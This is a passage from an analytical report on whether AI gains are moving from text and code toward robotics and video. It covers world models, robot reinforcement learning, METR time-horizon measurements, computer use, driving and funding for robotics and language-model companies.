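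EgoScale also provides the best evidence against Brooks's argument. Its robots used tongs, separated single cards and operated syringes, relying only on cameras and readings from their own joints. Two of the cameras were on the wrists, where they could capture an object tilting or slipping. Vision can therefore replace touch in some tasks that require fine finger control, although a score of 0.71, which includes partial credit, is far from human dexterity.

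Another reply is that human video doesn't have to teach force, because the robot demonstrations that follow pretraining contain the commands that determine how much force the robot applies. *HumanScale*, by Ma and colleagues, proposes this approach to the embodiment gap as a whole. But teleoperators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so their demonstrations may be poor examples of delicate work.

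Researchers could also record touch directly. *Open-HumanWAM* cites Being-H0.8, a model that learns from human video and touch data together. If touch proves essential, the huge stock of existing video will be less useful for dexterous work, and companies will have to pay people to repeat many of the same tasks while wearing sensors. Like teleoperation, this would require new recordings, but it wouldn't require a robot for each worker.

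## Experiments with simulation, generated video and robots' own practice

Recordings of robots and people show only what somebody chose to do. Language models get past this limit by learning from their own attempts at tasks whose answers can be checked. A robot could do the same in a physics simulator, in a video model that predicts the results of its movements, or in the real world.

### Practice in a physics simulator

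A physics simulator calculates how bodies move from their shape, mass, friction and the forces on them. It can run thousands of copies of a robot at once, and a fall damages no hardware. But its values never match the real robot's exactly, so a policy can learn habits that work only in the simulator. To prevent this, engineers use domain randomization, giving each copy a different friction, weight, motor strength and sensor delay. The policy then has to learn behaviour that works across the whole range, which is meant to include the real robot's values.

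Training in simulation works very well for walking. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) reported that a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in twenty. The policies then worked on the real robot. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki et al., 2022), a similar robot with a simulator-trained policy completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. A walking robot mainly has to control its own body, which its makers know in detail, and it can usually correct a slightly wrong step with the next one.

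Handling objects is harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a box, but a shirt can crumple in so many ways that a simulator has to track thousands of points. A robot's grip on a wet glass depends on friction over small patches of contact, and an error of a fraction of a millimetre can make a plug jam in its socket. Randomization also helps less, because there may be no single movement that works across the whole range of simulated conditions.

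In OpenAI's 2019 paper *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a real hand completed 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones, in ten attempts at each, after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A cube is rigid, so it is easier to simulate than a shirt. Simulators have improved since then, but Wang and colleagues still found in 2026 that adding simulated recordings to a robot model's pretraining made the model worse at three of four real tasks.

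A simulator can also restore a scene exactly, which is impossible with a real robot, so different movements can be tried from the same starting point. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OPENWAM*, used this to teach a model what happens when a movement goes wrong. They returned a simulated robot to the same moment many times and ran a different series of movements each time. The model then matched a series of movements to the correct one of 16 outcomes 71.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% after training on successful demonstrations alone.

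Robots can also learn from poor attempts. In *LDA-1B*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected over 30,000 hours of human and robot data, including 8,600 hours from simulators. Their model learned what to do only from good recordings, but it learned to predict the effects of movements from both good and clumsy ones. Using low-quality recordings that developers normally discard improved its fine-tuned performance by 10%.

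### DreamDojo

A world model learns from video, so developers don't have to specify the physics of objects such as shirts by hand. Robot developers use these models to generate practice for robots, to test a policy, or to serve as the policy itself.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at NVIDIA by training a general video generator on 44,711 hours of first-person video. The video doesn't include robot commands. To make up for this, software compresses the change between two neighbouring frames into 32 numbers, then has to rebuild the second frame using only the first frame and those numbers. Because 32 numbers can't hold a whole picture, they mostly capture the movement.

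DreamDojo learned to predict video from these codes. The researchers then replaced the codes with a real robot's commands and trained the model on a smaller amount of data from that robot. In a test with unfamiliar objects, pretraining on plain video did not reduce the prediction error, but pretraining with the codes cut the average squared error by about 9%. Pretraining with accurate hand tracking from special headsets was only slightly better.

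The full model has 14 billion parameters. In 73.5% of comparisons on unfamiliar scenes, volunteers preferred its physics to the original video generator's. A faster version of the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model produces about 11 frames a second, fast enough for a person to steer a virtual robot live.

DreamDojo is also fast enough to help a real robot choose its next movement. For a fruit-packing task, five versions of a policy each proposed a movement, DreamDojo generated a video of each result, and another model picked the movement that looked closest to completing the task. In one group of policies, this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single version. The test used only ten scenes, and Gao and colleagues note that DreamDojo is unreliable for uncommon actions such as slapping.

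### Testing a policy inside a model

Robot developers need a quick way to compare policies, because prediction error is a poor guide to success and real trials are slow. According to 1X, fully testing one version of its humanoid's policy in varied homes takes days to weeks, and one round of training can produce dozens of versions.

The 1X World Model receives a few camera frames and the exact movements a policy proposes. It generates about four seconds of video and a score for how likely the task is to succeed. 1X pretrained it on web video, then trained it on recordings of its own robots labeled as successes or failures. On a task of moving objects between shelves, the model correctly predicted the outcome of 63% of attempts, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a much larger set of recordings from another task raised this to 71%.

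That is an unreliable way to judge any single attempt, but it can still be used to compare policies. Suppose it is right 70% of the time about successes and failures alike. A policy that succeeds in 57.5% of attempts will appear to succeed in 53%, and one that succeeds in 42.5% will appear to succeed in 47%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, but the better policy still scores higher. Picking it correctly nine times out of ten would take about 230 generated attempts per policy, compared with about 36 real ones. The extra attempts are worthwhile because generating them doesn't require a robot.

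The calculation fails if the model's errors favour one policy. 1X found that without recordings of failures, its model was too optimistic. For instance, objects shifted into easier positions, and grasps that should have missed succeeded. Failures that people staged helped little because they didn't resemble a policy's real mistakes. The most useful data came from robots acting and failing on their own.

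DreamDojo also often overestimated success rates. Gao and colleagues ran successive versions of one fruit-packing policy in 20 real scenes and in generated copies of them. The real and generated success rates had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A correlation that strong is easier to get when the versions range from barely trained to fully trained, and the experiment covered only one task. The scores are therefore good for ranking versions of a policy, but a customer can't yet use them to predict how often the robot will succeed.

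A biased model is riskier to use for training, since reinforcement learning will find and exploit its errors. But in *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Success rose from 22% to 68% on the laptop task and from 33% to 83% on a task with a cup.

### DreamZero

NVIDIA's DreamZero is a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, built on a generator already trained on web video. Ye and colleagues then trained it on about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets, and tested the robot in new places with new objects.

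| | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on ten practised tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Progress on ten new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |

The VLA had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of hours of robot data. The new tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces, so the result supports the idea that web video teaches movements missing from the robot recordings. However, the progress measure includes partly finished work. On a second robot, where the researchers also counted completed tasks, DreamZero completed new tasks in 9 of 40 attempts, compared with 5 and 3 for two VLAs.

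When DreamZero failed, the generated video was usually wrong and the robot did what the video showed. Better video generators should therefore make better robots. Consistent with this, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 50% on simple tasks, while a 5-billion-parameter version scored 21%. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing new tasks raised progress on nine of those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%, but there were so few trials that the margin of error is nearly as large as the gain.

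Speed was a major obstacle because DreamZero at first needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut this to 0.15 seconds, but the robot then needed two of NVIDIA's most powerful processors, while many VLAs run faster on a consumer graphics card. DreamZero also has a memory of only about six seconds and struggles with work that needs sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

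Later models address some of these problems. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch for robots, using movement codes that software extracted from unlabelled web video. The model adapts to a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations and predicts the next stretch of video while the robot is still moving.

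### Practice on physical robots

A robot that practices on the real job trains in the same conditions it will work in. Physical Intelligence used this kind of practice successfully for long household and factory tasks in November 2025. *π∗0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring rule that subtracts points for every moment until the robot succeeds, and many more if it fails. A second model learns to estimate from the camera images how much time is left until the robot succeeds.

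Suppose that model estimates that 40 seconds remain before a movement, the movement takes 5 seconds, and the new estimate is 30 seconds. The movement saved 5 seconds, so it has a positive advantage. The policy trains on both good and bad movements, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and always gets the "positive" label when the robot is working. GRPO, a method commonly used for language models, instead compares several attempts from the same starting point, which a robot can't reproduce exactly.

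Three tasks had two rounds of practice each. The hours below are upper limits, which assume that every attempt ran until the time limit used in testing:

| Task | Attempts | Hours, at most | Attempts with human corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 33 | 0 | 50% more items per hour |
| Folding one shirt, collar up | 1,200 | 67 | 0 | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 1,920 | 320 | 720 | Twice as many boxes per hour |

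Practice more than doubled the robots' hourly output and roughly halved their failures on espresso making and a harder laundry task. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Practice can be much shorter if it concentrates on the hardest few seconds of a task. In *RL Token*, also from Physical Intelligence, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) left the large robot model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust the robot's movements at the critical moment, such as when a screwdriver meets a screw. With 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, the robot did that part up to three times faster, and success on a difficult screw task rose from 20% to 65%.

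The robot also found methods nobody had demonstrated. If an Ethernet plug caught on the edge of its port, the robot pressed and wiggled it until it slid in. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a robot better techniques than people showed it, but Xu and colleagues still began with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task. Robots, like language models, can learn from practice only if they already succeed some of the time.

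### How much human help remains

When a robot is about to fail, a person can take over and show it how to recover. *BEE* (2026) calls these corrections indispensable for precise work, because free experimentation on real robots costs too much. Its method learns how a person would correct a movement, and in which directions people's corrections are consistent. It averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for RL Token with the same amount of practice, and needed the fewest corrections on the real tasks.

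Groups of robots can pool their practice. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one policy across eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95% with the help of human corrections.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) went further, using up to 96 robots and no new human corrections. People first trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections. Whenever a robot failed, software searched the whole group's successful attempts for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure. The policy then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments. The success rate for packing a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, each measured over 120 trials on robots that had supplied none of the training data. Larger groups generally did better.

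With this method, an operator no longer has to steer the robot out of trouble, which was the most skilled part of the work. People still had to reset the scene and record whether each attempt succeeded. The method also imitates only successful movements, so it makes a fairly good policy reliable but can't teach a robot a task that the whole group fails at. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale.

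### A day of practice for a program and a robot arm

If a model writes 30,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second for a coding task and the tests take a minute, each attempt lasts six minutes. If a robot needs the full 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt and a person needs a minute to crumple it again, each attempt lasts about four minutes and 20 seconds. An automated test bench cited by 1X resets and scores simple tabletop tasks, completing up to about 850 attempts a day.

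| | Time per attempt | Attempts a day, one copy | Attempts a day, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding environment | 6 minutes | 240 | 240,000 |
| Robot arm with a person, eight-hour shift | 4 minutes 20 seconds | 110 | 110,000 |
| Robot arm with automatic resets, all day | 1 minute 42 seconds | 850 | 850,000 |

One robot arm can make attempts almost as fast as one coding environment, and sometimes faster. Its attempts don't necessarily cost more, either. At $15 per million tokens, the coding attempt costs $0.45. If a person earning $25 an hour resets four arms in turn, the labor also costs about $0.45 per attempt, not counting the robots and their computing.

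Robot practice differs from coding practice mainly in being harder to scale up. A developer can rent a thousand coding environments for an afternoon, each with a different problem. A thousand robot arms have to be bought and housed, and at four arms per person they need 250 people to tend them. Someone also has to bring new objects, such as different shirts to fold, to vary the practice. DeepSeek's R1-Zero practised on about 208,000 distinct questions, while the 96-robot experiment covered five tasks.

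Practicing precise tasks involves more waiting. In one of the RL Token experiments, collecting five minutes of useful data took about 40 minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour day yields about one hour of useful data.

Faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, even though a robot is harder to restart than a crashed program. Something went wrong among the 96 robots every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. However, these were tabletop tasks, and a humanoid falling down the stairs in someone's home would be a much more expensive failure.

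Automatic judging remains the weakest point. Most of these robot experiments relied on a person to decide whether an attempt had worked, whereas a test suite gives the same result every time. If world models could be used to judge attempts reliably, they would also ease the reset problem, because a developer could start any number of generated attempts from a single picture. 1X wants to use its model this way, collecting the moments when robots fail in customers' homes and testing every new policy on them.

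## Measured progress in each kind of task

Scores in text and code are rising faster than before. If a shortage of text were already moving the largest AI gains elsewhere, those scores would be rising more slowly, and scores in visual and physical tasks would be rising faster. Progress in those tasks is harder to judge, because the tests are fewer, older or run by the companies that built the systems.

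### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, using more than fifty benchmarks according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. A single test can't separate the best models once they get nearly everything right, but an index can still separate them by their results on harder tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

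Epoch AI fitted one trend to the best reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and another to the best models without this training. The non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The trend predicted 168 for that date, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the best score would have been about 146. Early scores are less certain. Globaia gives the original GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI gives it 126 in its September 2026 data.

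The timing of recent progress fits poorly with the shift claim. The training sets that developers disclose have barely grown since April 2025, apart from Xiaomi's, yet the index has risen 27 points from that month's best score of 147, or about 17 points a year. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their training sets, so they may have found much more text. But Epoch AI noted in an earlier analysis that progress sped up at roughly the time when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Neither depends mainly on new web pages.

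The older approach had not clearly levelled off either. GPT-4.5, the last model in the non-reasoning trend, scored two points above it.

Progress in Anthropic's models has accelerated more sharply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the speed-up to help from AI models.

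That explanation is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

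### The length of task a model can finish

METR also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, and that models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

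To find the horizon, METR has each model attempt a large set of software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The average β on METR's software tasks is about 0.6. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The same model's horizon at 80% success would be about 24 minutes.

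The horizons below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the last, which Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes to The Information:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
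| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a work week |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months.

Progress has also outrun some informed forecasts, including one discussed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a work week. By March, Cotra already considered that forecast much too low.

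The individual figures are rough. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of its upper limit. In May 2026 METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) also found that other reasonable choices of curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

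Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably explains some of the rise between GPT-4 and o1, but it doesn't explain the rise since then, because o1 was already past this range.

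### Mathematics and open problems

Scores in mathematics rose even faster. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard problems for testing models. On its hardest tier, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor, Claude Fable 5, scored 88% by mid-year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

A score of 88% leaves little room for improvement, but progress on open problems has no such limit. In November 2026 a proof obtained with Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which the blogger thezvi mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics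 of black holes and turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checked one in 30 hours.

Nobody had written the missing proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a model could not have copied it from its training text. That is strong evidence that a finite stock of human writing does not cap what models can do in mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about prose, because mathematics is the best case for training on checkable tasks. A handful of solved problems, however famous, also does not give a rate of progress.

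### Work without a clear right answer

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

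OpenAI's records of its own research work are less discouraging. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives these success rates for its coding agents:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By autumn the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could handle more than doubled within the year. Some of the change may have come from the researchers learning to give the agents more suitable work.

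Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run models for users and 29% of jobs building environments for training and evaluating other models. The human labour needed to build these environments is a bottleneck for reinforcement learning, and at that success rate agents can relieve only part of it.

Naam uses the same kind of company data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate practical ability. After an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, the horizon at 80% success was about 9 minutes for internal work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's tasks were 41 and 33 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work at Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's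 own index.

So ability in text and code is lower than the headline scores suggest, and progress in judgement may be much slower than in mathematics. This may be because reinforcement learning needs feedback on whether work is good, and for a research plan that feedback may take months to get. A shortage of text is a less obvious reason, and video would not provide the missing feedback.

### Computer use

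Operating a computer from screenshots is the easiest visual skill to compare with programming, because data on how long people take are available for both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates.

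One of the two computer-use tests was OSWorld, in which a model has to complete simple tasks by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Epoch AI reported that people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, when the best systems scored a little over 40%. The test's creators had examined 550 failures of earlier systems and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the system had planned the right steps.

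More visual data might help with that problem, but poor vision cannot account for the whole gap. In the other test, WebArena, models received the underlying structure of a web page instead of a picture, and their horizon was still about 50 times shorter than in software.

### A lower level with the same growth

A skill can be far behind and still improve just as fast, because growth rates measure ratios. Take a software horizon of 100 minutes and a computer-use horizon of 2 minutes in March 2025, both doubling every four months:

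| | March 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 13 hours | 53 hours |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Ratio | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Difference | 98 minutes | 13 hours | 52 hours |

The difference grows from under two hours to more than two days of work, while the ratio stays the same. A 50-fold increase takes 5.6 doublings, so computer use would always reach a given horizon about 23 months after software did. METR also put the lag at about two years.

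The software row is close to the actual result, a horizon of about a work week by autumn 2026. The computer-use row is only a projection. Confirming it would require a harder test than OSWorld, because a model with a 64-minute horizon would be expected to complete about 95% of OSWorld's typical two-minute tasks.

The largest gains would move to computer use only if its horizon doubled faster than the software horizon. METR did not find this in 2025. It also could not tell whether skills with short horizons would eventually catch up or stall, because computer use was the only area with a short horizon in its data.

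### Long video

Time horizons are not a useful measure of progress on video, because questions about longer videos are not much harder. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on clips under two minutes and 67% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from this slow decline and calculated that the model's success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That figure is weak evidence of ability, since a question about one scene in a long film may need no more steps than a question about a short clip.

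METR checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding a stronger relationship between video length and success rate. It ran a small model, GPT-4o mini, on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which includes labels for the relevant parts of each video. Doubling the length of the relevant parts changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

Gemini 1.5 Pro could already answer most questions about hour-long videos in 2024, so further gains on such tests will look small even if models come to understand video much better. Visual problem solving had more room to improve. The jump in maze solving from Veo 2 to Veo 3 shows that such skills can improve very quickly, although mazes are only one kind of puzzle.

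### Driving

Driving is the one physical task in METR's comparison with a clear trend. METR used reports from Tesla owners on how far their cars drove before the human took over. If takeovers come at random, the chance of driving for a time t without one is

e^(−t/k)

where k is the average time between takeovers. The chance falls to one half at 0.69k. An average of five hours between takeovers would therefore give a horizon of about three and a half hours.

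Tesla's driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every four months for software. At that rate, the software horizon would grow 32-fold in 20 months. Both are still improving exponentially, but the gap between them widens every year.

Coding and driving products also need different horizons. A programmer can run tests on a model's code and discard a bad attempt, so a model that succeeds half the time is useful. A car that averages five hours between takeovers would complete 90% of half-hour trips without help, which is far too few to remove the driver. Completing 99.99% of them would require an average of 5,000 hours between takeovers, a thousandfold improvement. At Tesla's rate, that would take almost 17 years.

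METR believed that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the data needed to calculate a trend. Since 2017, it has claimed thousands of miles between human interventions. At 30 miles an hour, 3,000 miles takes 100 hours, which would give a horizon of 69 hours. That is longer than the best software horizon in 2025, though METR cautioned that it is unclear how to interpret Waymo's claim. The horizon for driving can therefore be longer or shorter than the one for programming, depending on which cars are included.

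The owners' reports have weaknesses too. Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is.

### Robots

Robots score well on tasks their makers choose. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and GEN-1 reached 99% on several tasks. A live factory is more demanding than a laboratory, but the same parts appear in the same place all day, and a company can select a line that suits its robot.

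Success falls steeply when the task is new. DreamZero, Open-HumanWAM and Xiaomi's model each failed in about two thirds or more of their attempts at new tasks. The developers also ran these tests themselves, but they have little reason to understate their systems' abilities. A home robot would face conditions closer to those in these tests than to those on the factory line.

A public benchmark makes systems easier to compare because it tests them all on the same tasks. RoboDojo tests how well AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 beat the other leading general models in the same set-up and most systems built specifically for robots. In demonstrations on physical robots, Fable 5.2 also solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. Anthropic said the model had improved even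 on robot tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

This result supports the shift claim in that embodied skill is clearly improving. But some of the improvement comes from Fable 5.2, which developers built mainly for programming, finance and science. Most of the specialised systems it beat had been built around robot control from the start. Progress in robotics therefore does not require developers to turn away from text and code.

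RoboDojo is a simulation, however, so the result is better evidence about choosing movements than about handling real objects. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself. The result covers only one date, so it cannot show whether robots are improving faster than programming models.

### The lack of a common scale

Percentage-point gains are a poor way to compare progress. Suppose one robot's success rate rises from 40% to 70% and another's rises from 96% to 99%. The first gain is ten times as large in percentage points, but the second robot improved slightly more when measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Its odds rose 4.1-fold, from 24 to 99, while the first robot's rose 3.5-fold, from 0.67 to 2.33. On METR's curve with its average slope, these gains would equal 2.1 doublings in task length for the first robot and 2.4 for the second.

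The time a task takes a person is a better scale only where longer tasks are reliably harder for AI. This holds for programming problems but not for video. METR also found that the price clients paid for freelance coding jobs hardly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do them. For robots, time can be seriously misleading. A person can pick up a wet glass or plug in a charger in moments, but GEN-1's and Xiaomi's developers needed huge collections of recordings to approximate the touch and fine control these tasks require.

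The choice of benchmarks probably favours text and code. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. It adds that researchers may pick subjects where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

AI can surpass humans at closely related tasks years apart. Computers surpassed the best human chess players in 1997 but did not surpass the best Go players until 2016, although both games have fixed rules and no hidden information. An average of the two dates would have been wrong for both games, and an average for "embodied tasks" that includes driving, parcel sorting and folding laundry could mislead in the same way.

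## Where companies and investors put their effort

Investors are putting far more money into robots and world models than they did two years ago. They have also increased their investment in language models, where the sums are several times larger. Few of the people who changed fields or backed robotics companies say they did so because of a shortage of text.

### New companies for world models

The two best-known world-model companies each raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Yann LeCun left Meta to start one of them, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that it was seeking €500 million (about $586 million). Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March, before it was three months old, from investors including NVIDIA, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment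 office.

World Labs (2026) announced in February that it had raised $1 billion from investors including NVIDIA, AMD and Autodesk. Its founder, Fei-Fei Li, is known for pioneering work on image recognition. The company's first product, Marble, generates three-dimensional worlds from text, images or video. Li told a Bloomberg columnist, whose article appeared in Mint, that later-stage investors were still waiting for the technology to mature enough for practical use.

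Some of this money is for creative work and games rather than robots. World Labs lists storytelling and creative work among its aims, and ABC News reports that Louis Castricato's company, Overworld, is building video game scenes that adapt as a character moves through them. World-model companies may also be short of data. Li expects to rely heavily on synthetic data because detailed three-dimensional material is scarce online.

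The departures of well-known researchers are also weak evidence of where most people in the industry work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to around 5,300. That is about 3,300 more people at one language-model company, though not all of them do research.

### Venture funding for robots

Robotics companies raised $27.7 billion of venture capital in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, according to *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026). Robotics' share of all venture capital rose from 3.5% to 5.5%. The figures come from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. The total was $13.3 billion in 2021 and only slightly higher in 2024, so nearly all the growth since 2021 came in 2025.

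| Type of company | Funding in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and security | $8.0 billion | 29% |
| Industrial robots | $5.9 billion | 21% |
| Consumer robots | $5.3 billion | 19% |
| Robot software and AI | $3.4 billion | 12% |
| All others | $5.1 billion | 18% |

Robot software and AI, the category most relevant to a shift toward embodied tasks, received about an eighth of the funding. The true share for robot learning is higher, because some robot makers, such as the humanoid company Figure, develop their own AI. Defence funding grew by 139%, or about $4.7 billion, a third of the total increase. Most defence funding went to drones.

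Funding for robotics and physical AI companies continued to grow in 2026. It reached $33.4 billion in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to PitchBook data in HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る* (2026). Two defence companies, Anduril and the autonomous-ship builder Saronic, together raised a fifth of that. Among companies developing AI to control robots, Skild AI raised $1.4 billion and Physical Intelligence about $1 billion.

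Crunchbase, another database, shows a similar trend. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* (2026) reports that robotics startups raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier. Over the same period, total venture funding rose from $104 billion to $159 billion, according to Crunchbase figures in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). Robotics' share of venture funding therefore rose from about 4% to about 6%.

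### The scale of spending on language models

OpenAI and Anthropic raised about a third of the world's venture funding in the first nine months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Anthropic has since disclosed its spending commitments in its IPO filing, summarized in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). PitchBook (2026) mentions the announced purchase of Cursor, a four-year-old company that makes AI coding tools.

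| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| World Labs, raised in February 2026 | 1.0 |
| AMI Labs, raised in March 2026 | 1.03 |
| All robotics companies, raised in the first half of 2026 | 33.4 |
| Cursor, purchase price | 60 |
| Anthropic, commitments due within 12 months | 70 |
| Anthropic, raised from January to September 2026 | 95 |
| OpenAI, raised from January to September 2026 | 132 |
| Anthropic, all spending commitments | 895 |

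Robotics companies raised about $43 billion in the first nine months of the year, based on PitchBook's figure for the first half plus Crunchbase's for the third quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $227 billion in that time, about five times as much.

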